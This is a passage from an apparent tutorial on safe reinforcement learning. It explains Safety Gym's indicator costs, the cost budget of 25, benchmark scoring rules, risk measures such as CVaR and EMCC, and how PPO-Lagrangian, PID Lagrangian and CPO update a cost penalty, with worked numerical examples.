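| 9 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.00 | 4 |

At step 4, `info` contains `{'cost_hazards': 1.0, 'cost': 1.0}`. At step 10, both costs are 0 and a new entry, `goal_met`, appears because the robot has entered the goal circle. A program that expects the same entries at every step can break when one is missing. *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (Horizon Robotics, 2020) avoids this by filling in every missing entry with a default.

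In PointGoal1, safety conflicts with reward mostly because going round hazards takes time. If the robot had gone round this hazard, it would have travelled about 1.08 metres instead of 1, taking eleven steps instead of ten. Its reward would have been about the same, because the distance rewards add up to how much closer it gets to the goal, whatever the route. But the episode lasts 1,000 steps and there is always another goal, so if a hazard like this one blocked the way every time, an agent that ignored costs would reach about a tenth more goals.

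### What a cost of 1 means

The cost function first measures how far the robot has gone into the hazard by subtracting the robot's distance to the centre from the hazard's radius. For steps 3 to 6, this gives 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, or 0.40 in total. A setting called `constrain_indicator`, on by default, then replaces every positive number with 1. All the benchmark environments use this *indicator* cost.

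With an indicator, the episode cost is the number of unsafe steps, and the cost rate is the fraction of all steps that were unsafe. Four unsafe steps are easier to judge than 0.40 units of depth added up over time. Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends restricting costs to indicators because it makes the designer's task easier.

But the indicator measures how long unsafe behaviour lasts, not how bad it is. If the robot in the example had crossed the hazard at half the speed, its cost would have been 7 instead of 4. This makes sense for a patch of spilled acid, where longer exposure does more harm, but less sense for collisions. A robot that rams a pillar and bounces off within one step has a cost of 1, while one that leans gently on a pillar for twenty steps has a cost of 20. A designer can't correct this by giving some collisions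 a greater weight while the indicator is on, because a cost of 100 for touching a gremlin also becomes 1.

An indicator cost also gives the agent no warning that it is near a hazard, because a robot one centimetre outside the hazard has the same cost as one two metres away. This may make it harder to learn behaviour with very low cost. *AutoCost* (2023) reports that CPO and another constrained algorithm reduced the average cost in Safety Gym to 0.5 when that was the limit, but did not reach zero when the limit was zero. It links such failures to indicator costs. The comparison doesn't establish that link, because an agent that learns about hazards by entering them would also have trouble reaching zero with a graded cost.

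The aggregate cost is also an indicator. If the robot touches a gremlin while it is inside a hazard, `info` records 1 for the gremlin, 1 for the hazard and 1 for the aggregate. Ray and colleagues used only the aggregate in their experiments, so a single constraint covered every kind of harm. An agent in Button1 could meet it by entering fewer hazards while hitting more gremlins. A constrained Markov decision process can set a separate limit for each kind of harm, and `info` provides the separate costs this requires, but a student who follows the benchmark will use only the aggregate.

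In PointGoal1, the cost doesn't include collisions with the vase. If the robot had knocked it over at step 8, the cost in the table would still be 0. In the videos OpenAI released with the suite, a red light flashes around the robot whenever it incurs a cost, but hitting this vase would not trigger the light. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation shows that Push1 also has a pillar the robot can hit without incurring a cost, as well as two hazards that do add to the cost.

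Push1 probably includes a pillar that carries no cost so that its observations are the same size as those in Push2, since `Engine` creates a lidar for pillars only if the scene contains at least one. A policy trained at level 1 can then run at level 2 without changes to its network. But it will have learned at level 1 that touching pillars, or vases in Goal, has no cost, and at level 2 it does.

Ray and colleagues left it to the human designer to set the limit that determines whether a cost of 4 is acceptable. Under the limit of 25 from their own experiments, a robot could cross the hazard six times per episode, each time as in the table, and still satisfy the constraint.

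## The cost budget and the scoring rules

Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 for every constrained algorithm they tested. They did not explain the number, but which agents counted as safe depended on it, and later benchmarks used it too.

### What a budget of 25 allows

The experiments used the constrained problem from the first section, with plain sums over each episode and a single limit on the aggregate cost:

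maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, and E is the average over episodes. With indicator costs and episodes of 1,000 steps, a budget of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode, which corresponds to a cost rate of 25 / 1,000 = 0.025.

Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A robot that used exactly its budget in every episode would accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long, so its total would be 2.5 million. These numbers are reasonable when the hazards are simulated circles on a floor, but few people would accept them if the circles represented bystanders.

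The sums are undiscounted, so an unsafe step at the end of an episode counts as much as one at the start. Many papers instead write the constraint with a discount factor, which changes what the budget means. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost can't exceed 100, so a discounted limit of 25 would let an agent be unsafe about a quarter of the time. Papers that define the constraint this way may still report undiscounted costs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors, for example, compares the undiscounted episode cost with 25.

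### Three measures and a ranking

Ray and colleagues tracked three quantities during training and used their values at the end to compare algorithms:

- the return J_r, averaged over episodes
- the episode cost J_c, averaged over episodes
- the cost rate ρ_c, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of training steps

J_r and J_c describe the final policy, while ρ_c covers all of training. The main ranking rule is that any agent over budget is worse than any agent within it. If two agents within budget trained for equally long, one *dominates* the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. Four invented agents illustrate these rules.

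| Agent | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 26 | 0.020 |
| B | 12 | 24 | 0.040 |
| C | 10 | 24 | 0.030 |
| D (never moves) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A comes last because its final policy is one step over budget. Neither B nor C dominates the other, since B has the higher return and C the lower cost rate. No agent dominates D either, because none can have a lower cost rate than a robot that stands still in a safe spot. The rule therefore gives a partial order, and someone still has to decide how much harm in training to accept for more return.

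The rule also gives the final policy priority over safety during training. B took twice as many unsafe steps in training as A but ranks above it. This makes sense if the finished policy will run for much longer than the training did. It is an odd priority for a benchmark of safe exploration, though, because the cost rate only matters once an agent has passed the test on its final policy.

A strict cut-off is also sensitive to noise. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Lagrangian method on PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25. Over the last 5% of training, two versions averaged costs of 25.48 and 25.52, and the third averaged 30.84. They concluded that no method qualified, although two had exceeded the limit by about half an unsafe step per episode. Ray and colleagues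 were more lenient when they averaged over many environments, and accepted violations "within noise of zero".

### Scores relative to PPO

Returns and costs vary so much between environments that a plain average would mostly reflect the environments with the largest numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divided each result by that of PPO, which ignores costs, in the same environment. For the return and the cost rate this is a simple ratio. For the episode cost, they compared only the parts above the budget:

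normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c of PPO − d).

The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the budget is 25, PPO's cost is 50 and an agent's cost is 30. The agent is 5 over budget and PPO is 25 over, so the agent's normalised violation is 5/25 = 0.2. An agent at or below 25 scores 0, and PPO scores 1 if it exceeds the budget.

An agent can't make up for a violation in one environment by being extra careful in another, because the score never goes below 0. This floor also makes noise look like a violation. If PPO has a cost of 50 and two training runs end with costs of 22 and 28, the runs' average cost is exactly the budget of 25, but their normalised violations are 0 and 0.12, which average 0.06.

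The score also depends on PPO's cost. If PPO's cost is 150, the agent with a cost of 30 has a normalised violation of 5/125 = 0.04 instead of 0.2, although it does the same amount of harm. Dividing by PPO's return can distort results too. In the Safety-Gymnasium tables, one algorithm has a normalised return of 5.30 on PointPush1, meaning that its return was more than five times that of PPO, which optimises only reward. PPO had evidently learned that task badly, so its return was a poor baseline.

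Ray and colleagues recommended a set of six environments, SG6, for researchers who could not run all eighteen constrained environments. SG6 includes every robot, every task and both levels of difficulty. Four of the six environments use the Point robot, so an average over SG6 mostly reflects performance with the robot that is easiest to control.

### Why they chose the cost rate

Before 2019, researchers had no agreed way to measure harm during training. Some papers, including the one that introduced CPO, plotted cost over time and preferred the algorithm whose curve seemed to have fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues favoured counting because they wanted to measure *regret*, the total shortfall from ideal behaviour, over everything the agent did in training rather than in separate tests.

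"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" calls its choice of the cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gives several reasons for it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. A rate is more intuitive than a total and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. It also counts costs within the budget, which still carry risk. Finally, it is easy to check against the budget d, because the average training episode met the constraint if the cost rate times the episode length is at most d.

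The Safety Gym paper also admits two weaknesses in the cost rate. The first is that it doesn't reflect oscillation. A run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate, 0.025, as a run with a cost of 25 in every episode, although the first is less stable. The second is that a long run can "average away" a bad start. Suppose an agent has a cost of 100 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 20 in each episode after that. Its cost rate is 0.028 after 10,000 episodes, which is over the limit, but falls to about 0.021 after 100,000 episodes, which is under it. Over the same period, the total number of unsafe steps rises from 280,000 to 2,080,000.

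The cost rate is a good measure for comparing algorithms that train for the same length of time, as the benchmark's algorithms did on each robot. For a robot that learns in the real world, the total cost is probably more important, because a long period of safe operation after an injury doesn't make the injury less serious.

### What an average hides

Averaging also hides variation between a single policy's episodes, as in the storeroom example. Suppose one agent has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth. Both average 25 and satisfy the constraint, but other measures distinguish them.

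| Measure | 25 every time | 0 nine times, then 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Average episode cost | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes with a cost above 25 | 0% | 10% |
| Average cost in the worst tenth of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | 0% | 90% |

The steady agent is safer by the second and third measures but worse by the fourth. The right measure depends on the harm. If a machine can withstand short contact but breaks after a hundred steps of it, the steady agent is much better. If any contact ruins the product, the erratic agent is better, because it spoils one item in ten while the steady agent spoils them all.

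This happens with trained agents too. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, ran ten test episodes for each of three CPO agents on PointGoal1. The average cost was 42.6 overall and 85.2 in the worse half of the episodes, exactly twice as much, so the better half must have had no unsafe steps. TRPO-Lagrangian agents on a task with a one-legged hopping robot had an average cost of 15.1 overall and 15.2 in the worse half, so their cost barely varied.

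### Stricter constraints

The *chance constraint*, one of the stricter variants mentioned earlier, might require that no more than 5% of episodes have a cost of 50 or more, which the steady agent satisfies and the erratic one does not. But this constraint treats a cost of 50 and a cost of 1,000 alike, so it gives an agent that has already reached 50 no incentive to avoid further cost in that episode.

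*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, accounts for the size of the harm. But rare events take many episodes to measure, and with ten test episodes, the worst tenth is a single episode.

Training on CVaR does not guarantee a safe result either. WCSAC, one of the algorithms Eckel and colleagues tested, constrains the average cost over the worse half of outcomes instead of the average over all of them. On three Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, its final policies had average costs of about 93, 42 and 75, so they failed even the weaker requirement that the ordinary average stay within the limit. This result covers only one algorithm, with three runs per task.

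A *per-state constraint* limits the expected cost of the next action in every state. With costs of 0 or 1, this is the probability that the next step is unsafe. If that probability is never above 0.025, the expected cost of a 1,000-step episode can't exceed 25, so the per-state constraint implies the ordinary one. The reverse is not true, because an agent that deliberately drives through a hazard once per episode may stay well within 25 but violate the per-state limit at the edge of the hazard, where its next step is almost certain to be unsafe.

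The strictest option is a budget of zero. Costs cannot be negative, so the average can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero. Researchers still work on such hard constraints, often with the same environments. *SB-TRPO* (2025), for instance, uses navigation and speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. If Shah's objection holds, though, zero can be a target only for the finished policy when an agent has to discover the hazards for itself.

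These constraints all apply to one policy at a time, but training produces a long series of policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines learning as safe if every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. This is stricter than a limit on the cost rate, because a safe policy late in training can't compensate for a dangerous one at the start. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, there is a high probability that all the policies meet this limit. Its experiments estimate the policies' costs from separate test episodes, which Ray and colleagues had advised against relying on alone.

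### Measuring the longest unsafe stretch

Eckel and colleagues objected that the usual measures do not reflect how unsafe steps are distributed within an episode. Twenty-five steps in a row inside a hazard and twenty-five brief touches of its edge have the same cost. They considered the long stay more harmful and less useful for learning, since the agent learns where the hazard begins by touching its edge.

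Their alternative is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. During training, an algorithm collects experience in batches of one or more episodes. The calculation is:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch.
3. Average the results over the batches in a given part of training.

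In an episode of 1,000 steps, the long stay gives 25/1,000 = 0.025 and the separate touches give 0.001. Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC for each third of training. In their tables, they averaged only the highest tenth of the batch values to focus on the most dangerous behaviour.

They tested five algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task of their own in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering it. In the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. The worst unsafe stretches lasted about a fifth of an episode for CPO and half an episode for WCSAC, a difference that the cost rate does not show.

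The comparison between SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on PointCircle1 is less convincing. In this task, a robot earns reward for circling but has to stay between two boundaries. SAC-Lagrangian had a higher cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.17) but a lower EMCC in the last third (0.21 against 0.58). TRPO-Lagrangian collected twenty episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one. The highest of twenty values will usually be greater than a single value, so part of the EMCC difference may come from the batch size. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC does not have this problem, because CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower.

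Eckel and colleagues also reported that EMCC falls during training for *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from their latest batch, and concluded that the most dangerous exploration happens early. EMCC did fall in most of their results, but not in PointGoal1, where CPO's values barely changed (0.20, 0.19 and 0.19) and TRPO-Lagrangian's rose from 0.34 to 0.39.

A low EMCC is not enough to show that an agent is safe. In three versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest values late in training because it took a short route straight through the forbidden circle. Its final cost was about 9, above the limit of 5. For this reason, Eckel and colleagues recommended reading EMCC together with the cost curve. Like the indicator cost, EMCC measures only how long contact lasts, not how hard it is.

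Dividing an episode's cost by its length helps when episodes can end early, as they do for the hopping robot. If the robot falls at step 100 after 20 unsafe steps, its episode cost of 20 is within budget, even though it was unsafe for a fifth of the episode. The cost rate also shows this, since it divides cost by the number of steps.

### Which measures survived

Most later benchmarks kept the final return and the final cost as metrics. The main tables for Safety-Gymnasium give the return relative to PPO and the cost divided by the limit, so with a limit of 25, a cost of 30 becomes 1.2. This cost measure is easier to read than the 2019 formula and does not depend on PPO's cost. The main text does not use the cost rate, but a chart shows how often each algorithm was in categories such as "Strongly Unsafe" during training, which at least makes oscillation visible.

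One table also departs from the 2019 ranking rule by dividing the average normalised return by the average normalised cost to get a single score. An agent with a return of 1.2 and a cost of 2, twice the budget, scores 0.6, while one with a return of 0.5 that exactly meets the budget scores 0.5. The agent that breaks the constraint therefore scores higher, which is the kind of trade-off that constraints were supposed to rule out.

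*GUARD* did keep the cost rate, according to Eckel and colleagues. Tomilin and colleagues count how often each algorithm's final policy is safe and how often it earns the highest reward among the safe ones. They report violations during training in an appendix. They use ten training runs per algorithm, where Ray and colleagues used three, and show confidence intervals. An earlier project summary, *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), criticised most published results for giving averages without any measure of uncertainty and proposed separate sets of measures for training and testing.

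Other papers from 2026 also measure harm during training, but in a variety of ways:

- *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the average cost over all training episodes, the share of episodes over the limit, and the average excess in those episodes.
- *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses total cost during training as its safety measure.
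- *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the differences between cost and budget over training, and counts the sum as a violation if it is positive.
- *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes return and cost at the end of training as the typical measures, but prefers to count the training episodes in which the agent reached the goal without violating a constraint.

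When all episodes are equally long, the average cost in the ADRC paper is the cost rate multiplied by the episode length. The paper's other two measures fix the weakness that Ray and colleagues admitted. The run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 exceeds the limit by 25 in half of its episodes, while the steady run never exceeds it.

In the low-rank paper's sum, by contrast, an episode 25 under budget cancels one that is 25 over. Counting safe successes prevents one extreme episode from dominating the result, but it treats an episode with a single unsafe step as no better than one with 250. Papers therefore still report what is essentially the cost rate, though often under another name, and a reader who wants to compare harm during training across papers will often find that the numbers measure different things.

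### How 25 spread

Later work has kept Safety Gym's budget more than its cost rate. The published Safety-Gymnasium comparisons used a budget of 25, as did Eckel and colleagues on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and Tomilin and colleagues in 2026. Other settings from 2019 also remain in use. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for Safe Policy Optimization, the algorithm library released with Safety-Gymnasium, explains that its experiments run for 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo, to match Safety Gym.

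Software makes it easy to adopt a budget without thinking about it. The quick-start example in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* creates a PPO-Lagrangian agent for PointGoal1 in one line and trains it in another, with all settings taken from a preset file, so a student who copies it never has to type a budget. FSRL, another library of constrained algorithms, has a `cost_limit` setting for the budget. Unless the student changes the number a library supplies, it becomes their definition of acceptable harm.

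The same cost budget can be lenient in one task and severe in another. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, PPO's cost on PointGoal1 was about 48, or 1.93 times the budget, so an agent has to cut it roughly in half. On a task where a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, PPO's cost was about 958, so an agent has to cut it by 97% to meet the same budget.

Spoor and colleagues argued that people often set cost limits arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive the limit is in a particular task. For each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained policies with 25 different fixed penalties, ten times each, and plotted the return against the cost. On PointCircle1, the return drops steeply when the cost goes below about 20 but hardly changes above that. On PointButton1, the return rises fairly evenly with the cost.

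The choice of limit can therefore change the result of a comparison. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 22.83 with a limit of 25 and 6.62 with a limit of 10. On PointCircle1, a fixed penalty did best at a limit of 10, and a more elaborate way of adjusting the penalty did best at 25. The PointCircle1 returns were close together compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that the order really changed, but they are still a good reason not to declare a winner from one limit.

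Spoor and colleagues recommended testing at several limits, none of them 25. They proposed 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5 and 400 for three of the four speed-limit tasks. They chose these values from the shape of the curves, so that each task has one limit where staying safe means giving up a lot of reward and another where it means giving up little. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but a limit of 400 chosen for that purpose is no better than 25 as a judgement of how much harm is acceptable.

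## The algorithms students implement

Whatever limit a student chooses, the algorithm has to bring the agent's average cost down to it without giving up more reward than necessary. The easiest way to build one is to start from PPO, subtract a fixed penalty for cost, and then make the penalty adjust automatically, which gives PPO-Lagrangian. CPO, the main alternative in the 2019 release, computes a new penalty from scratch at every update.

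### PPO with a fixed penalty

After each batch of episodes, PPO evaluates the policy's actions using a *value function*, a second neural network that predicts the return from a given state. An action's *advantage*, written A, is the return that followed the action minus the return the network predicted. If the network predicts 12 and the robot collects 15 after turning left, turning left has an advantage of 3, and PPO makes it more probable in that state.

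A batch is a reliable guide only to policies similar to the one that produced it, so PPO limits how far it moves. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% in one update does not increase PPO's objective any further. The version that Ray and colleagues took from Spinning Up also ends an update early if the policy has changed too much.

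A fixed penalty takes one more line of code:

```
reward = reward - lam * info['cost']
```

The student then has to find a good fixed penalty λ by trial and error. (Python reserves the word `lambda`, so programs usually write `lam`.) A thorough search can take a lot of computation. The revised version of a study by Spoor and colleagues, first released as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used 250 fixed-penalty runs for each task, with penalties between 0.1 and 10. Each run took about 23 core-hours, for a total of about 5,750 core-hours per task, and the best penalty depended on both the task and the limit.

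### Deriving an adjustable penalty

Lagrangian methods replace the constrained problem with one that has no constraint but two players:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ), where L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the penalty per unit of cost. We can check that this is the same problem by holding the policy fixed and minimising over λ. If the policy has a cost of 30 and the limit is 25, then L = J_r − 5λ, which falls without bound as λ grows. If the cost is 20, then L = J_r + 5λ, which has its minimum, J_r, at λ = 0. The inner minimisation therefore gives each feasible policy its ordinary return and every other policy a score of minus infinity, so the outer maximisation selects the feasible policy with the highest return.

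A program can't carry out the inner minimisation literally, because for almost any fixed policy the answer is either zero or infinity. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a "bang-bang" response and points out that it occurs even when the cost is known exactly. Practical algorithms take small steps for both players instead. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a step downhill gives

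λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is the step size. The slope with respect to the policy's parameters is ∇J_r − λ∇J_c. The budget d has dropped out of this second expression because it is a constant, so the policy responds only to the current price. The budget affects the policy solely through the update of λ.

In the two-route example, the agent prefers the fast route when λ is below 0.12 and the slow one when it is above. Suppose the agent always switches to the better route before the next batch, λ starts at 0, and η = 0.001. Each batch on the fast route has a cost of 50, 25 over budget, so λ rises by 0.025 and reaches 0.125 after five batches. The agent then takes the slow route, λ falls back to 0.100, the agent returns to the fast route, and the cycle repeats. On average the agent spends half its time on each route, which is the best feasible mixture and which no fixed penalty could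 single out. But each individual policy has a cost of either 50 or 0, so whether the last one is within budget depends on when training stops.

PPO changes the policy gradually, so a real run would switch less abruptly. The convergence proof that Spoor and colleagues cite requires the policy to adapt much faster than λ. If a student follows this requirement strictly, λ takes a long time to respond to a dangerous policy.

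### PPO-Lagrangian in pseudocode

The complete algorithm looks like this:

```
λ = 0
repeat until training ends:
    run the current policy for a batch of episodes
    J_c = average episode cost in the batch

    fit V_r to the returns and V_c to the summed costs
    A_r = reward advantages, from the rewards and V_r
    A_c = cost advantages, from the costs and V_c

    λ = max(0, λ + η * (J_c - d))
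    A = A_r - λ * A_c

    repeat several times over the batch:
        ratio = new probability / old probability
        adjust the policy to increase the average of
            min(ratio * A, clip(ratio, 1-ε, 1+ε) * A)
        stop early if the policy has changed too much
```

Reward and cost have separate value functions, V_r and V_c, because λ keeps changing. Neither function depends on λ, whereas a single network that predicted reward minus λ times cost would have to relearn its predictions after every change in λ.

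For the Point and Car robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. A run of 10 million steps contains only about 333 such batches, so if λ changes once per batch, it must reach the right level within a few hundred updates.

Implementations differ in ways that matter when students compare results. The pseudocode puts the combined advantage inside PPO's clipped formula, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. In *CS885 Lecture 10*, from a University of Waterloo course, Poupart (2025) clips only the reward part and subtracts the cost part unclipped, so a costly action can keep losing probability after clipping has reduced the reward part's gradient to zero. He also compares the budget with a discounted cost.

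Poupart also lets λ take any value instead of cutting it off at zero, and keeps the penalty positive by using softplus(λ) = ln(1 + e^λ) as the weight on cost. This weight is 0.69 at λ = 0, so an agent that starts there already has a penalty. Without a floor, λ can also drift far below zero, which the cut-off prevents. Suppose an untrained robot hardly moves and stays 20 under the cost limit for 50 batches. With η = 0.05, λ falls to −50. If the robot then learns to drive and goes 35 over the limit, λ rises by 1.75 per batch and needs about 29 batches to get back to zero, during which the robot can break the limit with almost no penalty.

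Students also choose how to scale the policy's step. When λ is 9, the cost term has nine times the weight of the reward term, and the combined gradient can become very large. Dividing it by 1 + λ changes the weights to 1/10 and 9/10, and the two weights add up to 1 for any λ. Spoor and colleagues used these normalized weights and also rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gave the two equal influence. With this rescaling, doubling all the rewards no longer changes the balance set by a given λ, as it did in the two-route example.

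### Why the penalty overshoots

Suppose a student sets η = 0.05 and d = 25, and the first three batches have average episode costs of 60, 45 and 15.

| Batch | Episode cost | Cost minus budget | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | +1.00 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | −0.50 | 2.25 |

After the third batch, the agent's cost is well below the limit, but λ is higher than it was after the first batch, when the cost was highest. This is because λ is the sum of all past differences between the cost and the limit, multiplied by η: (35 + 20 − 10) × 0.05 = 2.25. If the cost stayed at 15, λ would take five more batches to reach zero.

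While λ is still high, the agent is penalised heavily for small risks and becomes too cautious, so its cost may fall further. Once λ has come down, risky behaviour becomes worthwhile again, the cost rises above the budget, and λ is at first too low to stop it. The cost and the penalty can oscillate like this for a long time. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) had already described Lagrangian methods as easy to implement but prone to violating constraints during training, because λ may at any point have a value that favours an unsafe policy.

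Many libraries don't use the plain update. The example settings in Safe Policy Optimization start λ at 0.001 and update it once per batch with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.035. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also uses Adam, then sets λ to zero if the step makes it negative. Adam scales its steps by the typical size of recent gradients, so a first excess of either 35 or 3.5 moves λ by about 0.035. It also averages gradients over time. With Adam's usual settings, the costs in the table would take λ to about 0.036, 0.069 and 0.089. The penalty would still be rising after the third batch, although the agent was 10 under budget. Adam makes λ change more smoothly but respond later, and a student who checks a library's λ against the textbook formula will get a different value.

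The starting value and learning rate of λ also matter. *CSPO* (2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian often becomes overly conservative if λ starts high, and that a low start can lead to long violations or swings in cost. It also reports that the learning rate affected how much the cost oscillated. These comparisons come from a paper that promotes a competing method, but the textbook describes the same problem, in which the policy violates the constraint if λ reacts too slowly and becomes too conservative if λ reacts too strongly.

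### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated this as a problem in control engineering. A thermostat that sets the heating according to the total of all past temperature errors will overshoot for the same reason that λ does. Engineers call this *integral* control, and they usually combine it with a *proportional* term, which depends on the present error, and a *derivative* term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. Applied to the multiplier, the three terms give

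λ = max(0, K_P × e + K_I × I + K_D × D).

Here e = J_c − d is the current excess, I is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost has fallen. The three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, only the integral term remains, and the formula behaves like the ordinary update.

With K_I = 0.05 and K_P = 0.05, the costs of 60, 45 and 15 produce λ values of 3.50, 3.75 and 1.75. Compared with the ordinary update, the penalty is stronger while the agent is over budget, and it drops by 2.00 instead of 0.50 once the agent comes under. The derivative term is zero here because the cost only falls. If the next batch has a cost of 24, the agent is still within budget, so the ordinary update would lower λ to 2.20. A derivative gain of 0.05 adds 0.45 for the rise of 9, and the full controller gives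 2.60, which raises the penalty before the agent exceeds its budget.

Stooke and colleagues reported that their PID method performed better on Safety Gym and was less sensitive to its settings than the original algorithm, while being almost as simple. Later evidence is less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On a task with the Car robot, the PID method had a lower average cost (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against about 64). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* attributes oscillation to both the classical and the PID update, and proposes a more elaborate controller that includes both as special cases. Both papers were written by researchers promoting their own methods, who had an incentive to find fault with PID. But PID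 does give a student three gains to tune instead of one, and bad gains can make the oscillation worse.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO has no running total to overshoot. It builds on TRPO, which looks for the best new policy within a *trust region*, the set of policies that differ only slightly from the current one. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as their action probabilities move apart. CPO adds the cost budget as a second condition. At each update, in the form that *TRC* (2023) sets out, it looks for a new policy that solves

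maximise E[ratio × A_r]
subject to J_c + E[ratio × A_c] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

J_c is the cost of the current policy, discounted here by γ. The next term predicts how much the cost will change if the new policy favours actions with higher or lower cost advantages.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, starts by deriving an update that is guaranteed to improve the return and satisfy the constraints. That update penalises any difference between the old and new policies, and with γ close to 1 the penalty is so steep that the policy would barely change. CPO replaces the penalty with the trust region, which allows larger steps but provides only the weaker guarantee described in the second section.

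Even this problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network. A policy with two layers of 256 units, the size in the Safety Gym experiments, has more than 65,000 parameters. CPO therefore treats the reward and the cost as straight lines near the current policy. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to (J_c − d) + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

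A made-up policy with two parameters shows how the update works. Its reward gradient is g = (3, 4) and its cost gradient is b = (0, 10), so changing the first parameter affects only the reward, while raising the second increases both reward and cost. The trust region allows any step of length 1 or less, and the cost budget is 25.

| Present cost | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted new cost | Implied price of cost |
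|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | (0.6, 0.8) | +5 | 23 | 0 |
| 25 | (1, 0) | +3 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 31 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 25 | 0.625 |
| 45 | (0, −1) | −4 | 35 | none |

At a cost of 15, CPO takes the best step for reward because that step stays within budget. At 25, it can change only the first parameter. At 31, it has to lower the second parameter by 0.6, and it uses the rest of the trust region to recover the lost reward. The value in the last column has the same role as λ, but CPO calculates it from scratch at each step. It therefore drops to zero as soon as the constraint no longer affects the step, whereas in the earlier example λ was still 2.25 at a cost of 15.

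The last row is the *recovery step*. Lowering the cost from 45 to 25 would require reducing the second parameter by 2, which the trust region does not allow, so no feasible update exists. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. The general formula is x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) × H⁻¹b. An agent that starts far over the cost limit may need many such steps before it can work on its task again.

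### Where CPO goes wrong

The predicted costs in that table hold only if the straight lines are accurate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO's approximations match the true objective in value and slope at the current policy. A step away from that policy, the true cost may curve above the line. The predictions also rely on states that the old policy visited, and the new policy may take the robot into parts of the room that it rarely entered before.

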